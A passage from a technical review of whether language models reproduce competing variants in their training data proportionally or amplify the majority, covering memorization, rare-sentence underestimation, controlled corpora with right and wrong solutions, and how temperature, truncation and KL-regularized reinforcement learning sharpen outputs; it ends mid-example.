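Memorization also depended on when in training the texts appeared. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. Models memorized texts more strongly when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Two passages that appear equally often in the training data can therefore have very different frequencies in the output, so a single curve from p to p' can't fully describe how models copy passages.

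In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to noticeably lower the loss on that passage, but a difference in verbatim copying appeared only at 16 copies. Compounding should produce such a gap, because a small improvement on every token lowers the loss long before the model can reproduce the whole passage without a mistake.

The most extreme example is in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 14 models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorized most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized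 *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly the whole book from its first few words.

These experiments give the model the start of a passage and measure only how well it continues, so they don't repeat the measurement of Kandpal and colleagues at a larger scale. Better recall should bring a model's curve closer to the diagonal. It can't by itself take the curve above the diagonal, because a model that begins a passage in proportion to its frequency in the training data, and always finishes it, also produces it in proportion. To be conformist, the model would also have to begin common passages disproportionately often, or switch to them partway through other text.

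Repeated passages can also affect how well a model learns everything else. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text in which a tenth of the tokens came from a small pool of repeated documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the number of repeats by changing the size of the pool. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as one trained with 67% of the compute and no repetition.

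Proportional copying of the pool can't explain this damage. An ideal model that gave the repeated documents exactly 10% of its output would add only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats, to its total loss on each ordinary document, while the worst settings raised the average loss per token by 1.0 to 4.2%. Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between fitting the repeated documents and generalizing to others when the model's capacity is limited. A tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize, and documents in a very large pool don't repeat often enough to be worth memorizing. With a pool of intermediate size, rare variants elsewhere in the corpus may compete for capacity with documents the model has seen hundreds of times.

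### Rare sentences lose probability

Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in real text, so it is hard to tell whether a model underestimates it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

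The new models underestimated the probability of the test sentences, and more so for rarer ones. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average error in log-probability is the forward KL divergence, which is never negative. The dependence on rarity is more informative, but length may explain part of it. Rare sentences tend to be long, and a constant error of 0.1 nats per token would lead a model to underestimate the probability of a 10-token sentence by a factor of about 2.7 and that of a 60-token sentence by a factor of about 400.

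LeBrun and colleagues found that the most common sentences did not gain the probability that rare ones lost, as they should have if the models had been conformist. They also made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and the model gave these mostly ill-formed sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation of rare sentences at first, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

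The experiment also shows why a model shouldn't simply copy the counts of whole sentences. One of the example sentences has a true probability of about 2 in 10 trillion. If it occurred once in a training set of a million sentences, its share of the set would be nearly six million times its true probability.

A later test with a different artificial language found a fairly small error per token. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, generated 7.5 million sentences from a grammar with about 2.5 million rules and trained a small GPT-2 model on them. The model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, was 192.8, compared with a theoretical minimum of 183.1. The difference is about 0.05 nats per token, which adds up to 1.3 nats over a sentence of 25 tokens. The model would therefore give a typical sentence of that length little more than a quarter of its true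 probability.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. In the base models that Cao and colleagues studied, generated text was too random compared with the models' loss on human text. For each tenfold increase in model size, this excess shrank by only about 11% on prose but roughly halved on code. If pretraining made models favour the majority, we would expect too little randomness.

Comparisons with people support the same conclusion. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that when 75% of people chose the same word to complete a sentence, language models typically gave that word a probability of only about 25%. But people asked to complete a sentence may choose the obvious word more often than writers do, so the models' probabilities could still be close to the word frequencies in their training text.

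## Experiments with competing variants at known frequencies

Researchers can test whether a model copies in proportion by writing its training text themselves. They then know each variant's share of the text and can compare it with the probability the model gives that variant.

### What a test has to control

The test measures probabilities because the most likely answer alone reveals almost nothing about the copying curve. A model that copies a 70/30 split in proportion always gives the more common answer the higher probability. So does a model that follows the power rule with f = 2 or f = 0.5, because raising odds above 1 to a positive power keeps them above 1. A test that counts how often the more common answer ranks first would give all three models 100%.

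An even split doesn't help either. Proportional and conformist copying both leave 50/50 unchanged, so a departure from 50% there must have some other cause, such as content bias. With unequal shares the two effects mix, but several ratios can separate them. Suppose a model raises the odds of A to the power f because of how common A is, and then multiplies them by b because of what A is. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

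ln(output odds) = ln b + f × ln(input odds)

The height of the line at an even split measures content bias, and the slope measures conformity. In the earlier example where "adviser" rises from 70% to 78.4%, swapping the two variants' frequencies gives a slope of 1.52 and b = 1 if majority copying caused the rise, but a slope of exactly 1 if content bias did. Two ratios are enough to draw the line, but testing whether it is straight takes more.

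Every score also needs a frequency-matching null, the score of a model that only reproduces training frequencies. This null is often counterintuitive. In the test that counts wins, for example, it is 100% for any uneven split, although random guessing would score 50%.

### S-shaped curves without conformity

Researchers who study wild animals usually can't control the share of each variant, so they often infer conformity from an S-shaped curve. Critics have used simulations to argue that this inference is unreliable. They had 100 individuals start with variant A or B at random and copy one another up to 10,000 times. S-shaped curves appeared even without conformity, either when everyone preferred the same variant or when everyone copied the same five individuals.

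Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran these simulations and traced the curve for preferences to the way the critics had pooled their data. A simple model makes the problem visible. Suppose each individual meets one other, always takes up the preferred variant if the other has it, and takes up the less preferred one with probability q. If everyone prefers A, its share goes from p to

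p' = p + (1 − q) p(1 − p)

This curve lies above the diagonal everywhere. If everyone prefers B, the plus becomes a minus and the curve lies below the diagonal, so neither curve is S-shaped. But all the runs started near 50/50 and the preferred variant nearly always gained, so shares of A above one half came almost entirely from runs where everyone preferred A, and shares below one half from runs where everyone preferred B. With q = 0.2, the pooled data would show A rising from 0.70 to 0.868 and falling from 0.30 to 0.132, which looks like very strong conformity. When Smaldino and colleagues started runs at every share from 0 to 100%, the S disappeared.

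Assigning spellings their shares of the corpus at random keeps content bias from being mistaken for conformist copying in language models. In a natural corpus, the spellings that are easier to learn may also be the ones that most writers have settled on. If so, content bias alone would raise the model's probability for common spellings above their share of the corpus and lower it for rare ones, even across hundreds of pairs.

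The curve for five demonstrators remained when the starting shares changed. Five individuals who copy one another soon agree on a variant by chance, and everybody then always copies that variant, even while only 70% of the population has it. But the effect was reliable only in groups of up to 100 with at most five demonstrators, and Smaldino and colleagues think field researchers would notice such influential individuals. The problem is easier to fix with a language model, because researchers can count the shares in the text the model trained on instead of among all the people who might have written it.

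Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who built the original simulations, accept in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* (2018) that the critique adds useful nuances, but maintain that their findings remain relevant. They later withdrew one of their arguments, about the time window in a study of great tits, in *Author Correction* (2019). Smaldino and colleagues call conformity a highly probable cause of an S-shaped curve but don't claim that it is the only possible one. Both sides therefore leave room for other causes and disagree mainly about how often those causes matter.

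### Problems with a right and a wrong solution

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the mistakes are random, so a step might give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of a type follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. In both versions, a model that only reproduced the training frequencies would split its probability evenly between the correct and wrong solutions.

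The obvious test is to check which of the two solutions the model finds more probable. For random mistakes this goes badly wrong because of what Krestnikov calls mass splitting. A problem has 12 possible wrong solutions on average. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but doesn't remember which mistake came with which problem. It gives the correct solution 50% and spreads the other 50% over the wrong ones, about 4.2% each. The correct solution then beats any single rival by twelve to one, even though the model gives truth no advantage over error. (This is the earlier example of yes and no again, where "No" was the most common string only because people who meant yes worded it in several ways.)

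Krestnikov's solution is to add up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

Under the null hypothesis, this share is exactly 50%, however many mistakes are possible. The table compares the share with two measures that use only the one mistake in the corpus. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems where the correct solution has the higher average log-probability per token. The last column is for the consistent false rule and uses only solutions of equal length.

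| Parameters | Correct against all possible mistakes | Correct against the one mistake in the corpus | Pair accuracy | Correct against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

In the largest of these models, correct solutions get 9 points more than their share of the corpus. The excess would be 27.6 points if measured against the one mistake in the corpus, and 37.4 points if measured by pair accuracy.

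The low figures for the smaller models don't show that they favour mistakes, because small models also give some probability to answers that occur nowhere in their training text. Krestnikov estimated how much by training models on a related corpus with no mistakes. Within a set of 18 possible answers, the smallest model still put 36% of the probability on wrong ones, while the model with 86 million parameters put only 0.3% there. In a different corpus, where each problem comes with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the correct share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters, and 59.4% at 86 million.

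Correct solutions had almost no advantage or disadvantage against a consistent false rule. The raw shares were slightly lower than those in the table, from 43.5 to 48.8%, because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which names were changed according to one fixed mapping, so that every "France" became "Japan". The original paragraph won 46 to 49% of the comparisons. A pair test is fair here because there is only one false version, so the share expected by chance is 50%.

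Another experiment shows that mass splitting alone can greatly raise pair accuracy. Krestnikov wrote corpora with several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, while the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov treated this increase as the main evidence that models favour correct solutions because unpredictable mistakes are harder to compress, but no longer counts it as evidence for that explanation.

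### Is the 59% a form of conformity?

Right and wrong solutions are equally common in this corpus, so conformity about right and wrong can't explain the 59%. Conformity about individual strings could. If the model doesn't know which mistake to expect, the correct solution is by far the most common single string, and a conformist model would exaggerate its lead. With N equally likely mistakes, the power rule gives the correct solution a share of

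1 / (1 + N^(1 − f))

With N = 12, an exponent of only about 1.15 produces 59%.

This explanation predicts that the correct share should rise with the number of possible mistakes, and another of Krestnikov's experiments tests that. Its false rule adds an offset, taken from a stored table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, to the product of two numbers. As the table grows, the number of possible wrong answers rises from 1 to as many as 18. With f = 1.15 and evenly spread mistakes, the correct share should rise from 50% to about 60%. In models with 86 million parameters, the shares for the four table sizes were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The models had partly learned the table, so the mistakes weren't evenly spread and the expected rise is smaller. Still, the share fell, which is some evidence against conformity about strings.

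A table with one entry is a consistent false rule, but it was an exception to the result for consistent rules. Correct answers got 55.6% against it, and 62.6% in the smallest model. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

A share of 59% raises the loss by only about 0.016 nats per solution above its minimum, which is at an even split, and a solution is dozens of characters long. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the model to correct the imbalance.

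### Mistakes that the model can predict

How well a model can predict the mistakes does seem to matter. To test this, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17.5 per problem, and changed only the rule for selecting among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which of ten offsets is added to the correct product. In harder versions, the offset depends on the sum of two or three last digits. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were new to them.

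When the mistakes in the corpus were random, correct answers got 54.5 to 56.8% of the probability across all model sizes. When a single digit determined the mistake, they got 43.1 to 44.7%. They got 47.6 to 49.2% in the harder versions, which Krestnikov ran only on the two smallest models. Under the null, they would get 50 to 51.3%. Half of the solutions were wrong in every version, so frequency can't explain the gap of more than ten points between random and single-digit mistakes. In the terms of cultural evolution, this effect is closest to a content bias, because it depends on what the wrong answers are like.

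Models with 474 million parameters still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong answer that the false rule would give, by about 65 to 35. Combining the two results, about 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, a bit under a quarter to the mistake the rule predicts, and about a third to other mistakes. A model that was simply worse at multiplication would give similar figures, and Krestnikov couldn't rule this out because the corpora also contained different problems.

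### More wrong solutions than right ones

The experiments so far use an even split of correct and incorrect solutions, which can't reveal conformity about right and wrong. Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora with two or four random mistakes for each correct solution. If the advantage of correct solutions were an ordinary content bias, it would multiply their odds by the same factor at every ratio. The table shows the resulting predictions, using the factor from the even split.

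| Mistakes per correct solution | Correct share of the corpus | Correct share in the model | Same, solutions of equal length | Prediction for equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% | – |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 25.1% |

In the last two rows, wrong solutions are the majority of the corpus, but the model gives them less probability than their share of it. With four mistakes per problem, they make up 80% of the corpus but only 64% of the model's probability. Conformity to the majority between right and wrong would have raised their probability above 80%.

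A constant content bias fits the equal-length figure for two mistakes per problem almost exactly, but it predicts too little for four. Conformity about strings also predicts too little for four. With about eight possible mistakes, the exponent that explains the 56.3% at an even split would give only about 21%, compared with the measured 36.1%. Fitting the straight line to the equal-length figures gives a slope of about 0.78, which would mean mild anticonformity on top of a content bias.

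That slope is tentative, since it comes from two training runs per ratio and correct solutions are never in the majority. Training on a corpus with four correct solutions for each mistake would be a good check. The correct share would rise from 80% to about 84% if the content bias were constant, but stay at about 80% if the fitted line held.

Krestnikov tested a consistent false rule at more ratios in models with 3.5 million parameters, but scored only pairs. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models gave its answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs. That share rose to 85% when the rule supplied 70% of the solutions, and to 90% when it supplied 80%.

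A perfect frequency matcher would give the false answer a probability of 60% in every problem, and so would prefer it in 100% of pairs. These numbers are all below that, so they are not evidence of conformity, even though each is higher than the false rule's share of the corpus.

Random variation between problems can account for the shortfall. If the model's log-odds were normally distributed around the proportional value, a standard deviation of 0.7 nats would give a score of 72% at 40/60, and one of about 1.06 nats would give 90% at 20/80. But doubling all the log-odds, as the power rule does with f = 2, would not change the winner of any pair, so the scores are equally compatible with proportional, conformist and anticonformist copying.

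### People with two biographies

Facts about invented people make a cleaner test than mathematics, because no answer is easier to work out than another. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They then continued training four pretrained models on these biographies and asked them for the disputed fact in five different wordings.

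On average, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Llama 3.2 1B gave both 0.40, and the pairs for OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B were equally close. Of the probability that went to these two answers, the split was never further from even than 51.2 to 48.8. The remaining 15 to 31% of the total probability went to other answers. This reflects incomplete learning of the facts rather than a shift between the variants. Models trained on only one biography per person also gave the right answer a probability of only 60 to 66%.

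An even average could hide large differences between people. A model that assigned 80% to the first answer for half of them and 80% to the second answer for the other half would have the same averages. The rankings suggest that this is not the main explanation, because in GPT-2 XL each answer was among the two most likely in at least 87% of the prompts, so both were in the top two together in at least 74%. But the top answer often changed with the wording. Each answer came first for at least one of the five wordings for about half of the people with GPT-2 XL, and for about two thirds with the other models. An experimenter who used a single prompt and recorded only the top answer could easily report that a model had kept one fact and lost the other.

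Pham and colleagues show that fine-tuning can leave two equally common facts with nearly equal probabilities when nothing else distinguishes them. They weren't trying to measure conformity, and couldn't have done so because they used only one ratio.

### Formal sources have an advantage

In real corpora, competing variants usually differ in more than frequency. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) created two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people and presented each set in five texts. One set was always in one style and the other in a different style. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they tested which version of each fact the model assigned higher probability.

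Facts from newspaper-style texts beat those from novel-style texts in 63.9% of the tests and those from social media posts in 60.7%. Facts in correctly spelled texts beat facts in poorly spelled ones in 59.5%. Newspapers and scientific reports did equally well. Newspaper facts still won when Li and colleagues rewrote the short, plain test sentences in the style of a novel, so the effect isn't just a match between the styles of the training text and the test. The effect was also stronger in larger Pythia models.

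In any study that takes its variants from natural text, a variant's frequency can be confounded with the style of the text it appears in. If the majority's variant appears mostly in edited prose and the minority's mostly in casual posts, the majority's variant could gain share without any conformity. Randomly swapping which style carries the majority's variant would remove the confound.

Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage arises because models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this with two groups of made-up newspapers that gave conflicting facts about people. For one set of people, nine neutral biographies agreed with a newspaper from group A and one agreed with a newspaper from group B. For a second set, the only evidence was one biography from each group. For the second set of people, the model assigned higher probability to group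 A's version more often than to group B's. This effect grew as the support for A became more lopsided and disappeared when support was equal. The same method removed the advantage of newspapers over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

The model's preference for sources that usually side with the majority could be conformity, but a good proportional copier would show it too. If neutral texts agree with group A nine times out of ten, such a copier should give A's version a probability of about 90% in a neutral sentence about a new person. The test sentences were short, plain statements much like neutral text. Li and colleagues report only how often the model favored A's version, not the probabilities needed to tell whether it gave that version more than 90%.

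### Changing the frequency of a construction

English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but hardly ever "donated the library the books". Some linguists argue that people learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second would also have worked, a process they call statistical preemption. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this idea by changing the frequencies of the competing forms in both directions. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences, using ten verbs that moderately favour one form.

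The unconventional form was initially about 0.9 bits per word more surprising than the conventional one. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form widened this gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unconventional form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits.

Proportional copying predicts no such asymmetry. Tripling the number of examples of either form changes the odds between them by a factor of three. The first steps of training should also be symmetrical. Suppose the forms start at 70% and 30%. Tripling the common form adds 140 examples for every 100 original ones, each with a push of 0.3 on the logit. Tripling the rare form adds 60 examples, each with a push of 0.7, so the total added push is 42 in both cases.

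This might be a sign that the common form gains more easily, as Guo and colleagues argue. They also point out a simpler possibility. The conventional form was already dominant in pretraining, so extra examples of it reinforce what the model has learned, while extra examples of the other form conflict with it. Making the two forms equally frequent narrowed the gap by 0.43 bits, a larger change than tripling the unconventional form produced. This is odd because, for a verb whose conventional form is twice as common, tripling the other form should have the larger effect, since it changes the ratio from two to one to two to three. Three passes over a small set of sentences probably don't bring the model close to the minimum of the loss, where its share of each form would match the share in the training data. The gap is also an average over all the words in a sentence, so it can't be converted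 into the share of each form.

### Human answers as a substitute for frequencies

When nobody has counted how often each variant appears in the training text, people's answers can be used as a substitute. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* does this with 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. The models gave popular answers a much lower probability than the share of people who chose them. The comparison favored the models because it used only the first piece of each word. The probability for "hive", for example, can include that of other words that start with the same piece.

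Part of the gap could arise because a model spreads probability over words that nobody in the survey wrote. The researchers therefore rescaled the model's probabilities so that those of the human answers added up to 1. Most of the popular answers still got too little probability, but those that nearly everyone gave may have got slightly too much. Such a pattern would give a curve that starts below the diagonal and ends above it, which resembles conformity.

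The people in the survey still weren't the model's demonstrators. A model that copied the writers exactly would look anticonformist if the people surveyed chose the obvious word more often than writers do, and conformist if they tried to be original. Psychologists also wrote the sentences for experiments, so the corpus may contain no matching contexts to count.

### Do models amplify the biases in their data?

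Many people believe that language models exaggerate the stereotypes in their training text, which would be a particularly harmful form of conformity. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) call models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias" and write that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the training data or the people who produced it.

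The paper by Marin-Llobet and colleagues is a commentary and contains no new experiment. They say that researchers did nearly all of the work it covers without access to the models' training data. Those researchers could compare models with people, but in most cases they couldn't have counted how often a stereotype appeared in a model's training text. A model that shows a larger effect than human volunteers may still be copying in proportion to its corpus, because what people write differs from how they answer in an experiment. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to release models from successive training stages, which would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

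Even with access to the training data, a researcher can compare a model's output with the wrong frequency. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, 800 with "she" and 200 with "he". In 120 of the passages with "he", the writer has already said "male nurse". The other 880 passages say only "nurse", and 800 of them, or 91%, continue with "she". If a model prompted with the plain word "nurse" gives "she" a probability of 91%, it has copied the proportion for that context exactly. A researcher who compared that figure with the 80% for all 1,000 passages would mistake it for amplification.

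Recording only the most likely pronoun also creates a false appearance of amplification, since "she" would then be recorded every time. To show convincingly that pretraining amplifies a stereotype, a study would have to measure how often the stereotype appears in the training data in the same contexts as the prompts, and compare that frequency with a base model's probabilities. Chatbots may still exaggerate stereotypes, since post-training and sampling can both do so after proportional pretraining.

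### The missing curve

None of these experiments both varies the ratio of the variants over its whole range and measures the probability the model gives each variant. Krestnikov's tests with unequal shares come closest, but they measure probabilities at only three ratios, and the tests with more ratios record only which variant the model preferred. Pham and colleagues measured probabilities at an even split, and Li and colleagues recorded only which variant the model preferred.

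A better test could use invented people, like those of Pham and colleagues, and give each person two possible employers with names of equal length. One employer would appear in 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the texts about that person, and the other in the rest. Choosing the more common name at random would cancel content bias, and training from scratch would avoid the influence of earlier pretraining.

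Such a test could detect quite weak conformity. Suppose the model's log-odds vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 nat, roughly what Krestnikov's pair scores imply if copying there was proportional. With 1,000 people at 30% and 1,000 at 70%, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.026. An exponent of 1.1, which moves a 70% majority only to 71.7%, would then be nearly four standard errors above 1, the value for proportional copying.

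## How sampling and post-training favour the majority

A base model that gives "adviser" a probability of 70% writes it 70% of the time only if the software samples from those probabilities unchanged. Software often sharpens or truncates them first. In a chatbot, post-training has already changed the weights that produce them. Either step can turn proportional copying into conformist copying.

### Temperature as an exponent

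To sample at temperature T, software divides every logit by T before applying softmax. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. The constant cancels, which leaves

exp(zᵥ/T) / Σ exp(zᵤ/T) = pᵥ^(1/T) / Σ pᵤ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T applies the power rule with f = 1/T, so it is conformist over tokens when T is below 1 and anticonformist when T is above 1.

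| Temperature | Exponent f | Share of "adviser" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.845 |
| 0 (greedy choice) | infinite | 1.0 |

Greedy choice always takes the likeliest token. It would turn a 51/49 split into 100/0 just as readily as a 70/30 split.

Temperature also has an approximate equivalent in the Boyd–Richerson formula. Take a share just above one half, p = ½ + ε. Its log-odds are about 4ε, so the power rule gives ½ + fε. In the other formula, p(1 − p) is about ¼ and 2p − 1 is 2ε, which gives ½ + (1 + D/2)ε. The two agree when

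D ≈ 2(f − 1) = 2(1/T − 1)

A temperature of 0.8 therefore corresponds to D = 0.5, and the two formulas still agree closely at a 70/30 split, where both give about 0.742. The maximum value of D is 1, which describes a learner who copies the majority of three demonstrators and corresponds to a temperature of about 0.67. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is more conformist than that.

### What truncation removes

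Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. A newer rule, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below some fraction of the top token's. In each case, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. These rules are meant to remove the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to spoil a long text.

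Truncation doesn't change the ratio between the tokens it keeps. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, a 70/30 split stays at 70/30, but a 92/8 split becomes 100/0 because the majority's token reaches the threshold alone. Truncation can therefore remove a rare variant completely, whereas a low temperature only makes it rarer. The transmission function for two variants follows the diagonal, with a sudden jump near each end.

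People also use these rules to try to make output more varied. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) points out that the rules change only the sharpness of the next-token distribution or the set of allowed tokens, and often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

### Tokens and whole answers

Software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which isn't the same as applying it to whole answers. Suppose 40% of writers name Boston as their favourite city, 30% name New York and 30% name New Orleans, and each word is one token. The first token is then "New" with probability 0.6 and "Boston" with probability 0.4.

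| Answer | Share in the model | T = 0.5 on each token | T = 0.5 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| New York | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| New Orleans | 30% | 35% | 26% |

Boston is the most common answer, so a conformist rule applied to whole answers would raise its share. Applying the rule to one token at a time lowers Boston's share, because "New" is the most common first word. Greedy decoding would never produce Boston, since it would always choose "New" first.

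The difference comes from the rescaling. For whole answers, the software would divide every p(y)^f by the same total. For tokens, it divides by a separate total at each step, and that total is smaller where the next token is uncertain. After "New", the total is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the probability of both cities that begin with "New".

A moderate shift towards the majority in individual choices, such as spellings, can also greatly increase the share of documents that follow the majority in every choice. If a document contains twenty independent 70/30 choices, a model sampled at T = 1 follows the majority in all twenty about once in 1,250 documents. At T = 0.5, it does so about once in 29.

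### Chess players and the majority vote

Favouring the majority can make a model better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on text transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated at most 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character, and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

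In the paper's simplified theoretical setting, a model with the lowest loss gives each move its average probability across the players, so at temperature 1 it can't beat the best player. Lowering the temperature favours the most common moves, much as a vote would. Suppose the players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, 10% each. The model then plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 0.5, and always under greedy choice. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the frequency of that mistake from 60% to 69%.

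Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best player exactly when greedy choice does. Their formal definition of temperature is unusual because it applies the softmax to the probabilities instead of the logits. At a temperature of 1, this formula turns a 70/30 split into about 60/40. In the experiments, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's original distribution unchanged, so the formula doesn't describe the sampling used there. The theorem holds under both definitions, since both approach greedy choice as the temperature falls to zero.

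Each model's rating came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

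The third model didn't surpass its best players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data weren't diverse enough, because a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. In positions that occurred over a hundred times, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But there were only three datasets, and a model of this size that plays from text alone may simply be unable to get much beyond 1500, which would also explain all three results.

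In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They invented a network of facts and simulated experts who each knew a random part of it and had random false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the experts' texts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, greedy decoding was over 80% accurate, while sampling at T = 1 was about as accurate as the experts. Only a minority of the answers in the text were right, but the wrong ones were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common single answer.

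Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can outperform its sources without conformist copying. If experts write mostly about what they know, proportional copying favours the better source in each context. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 10% on the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. A model that matches the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time on each subject, while each expert averages 50% across the two.

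### What a reward does to the shares

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more cross-entropy training on example answers. Developers then usually train the model to score well on a reward, such as a prediction of which answers people prefer or a check of whether an answer is right. To keep the model from drifting too far, many methods subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the model before this training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, the best possible model is

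π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. The odds between two answers are therefore the old odds multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 for "adviser" raises it from 70% to 86%, while the same advantage for "advisor" lowers "adviser" to 46%. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call common, that advantage multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, so only one answer is left.

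The distribution gets much sharper around whatever has the highest reward, which is a content bias in the terms of this report. If two answers have equal rewards, their ratio doesn't change, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a kind of collapse too, because an equally good answer that was rare stays rare. Researchers in cultural evolution would call keeping the ratio unchanged proportional transmission.

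They also argue that the output narrows because the reward and β usually produce a target with only one peak. They reject the popular explanation that the penalty narrows the output because it uses the mode-seeking reverse KL divergence, since a flexible model can match a target with many peaks under forward or reverse KL.

The formula describes where training would end, not how it gets there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers get the other 40%. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.6. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to an answer's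 logit is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward:

- For A, 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16
- For B, 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

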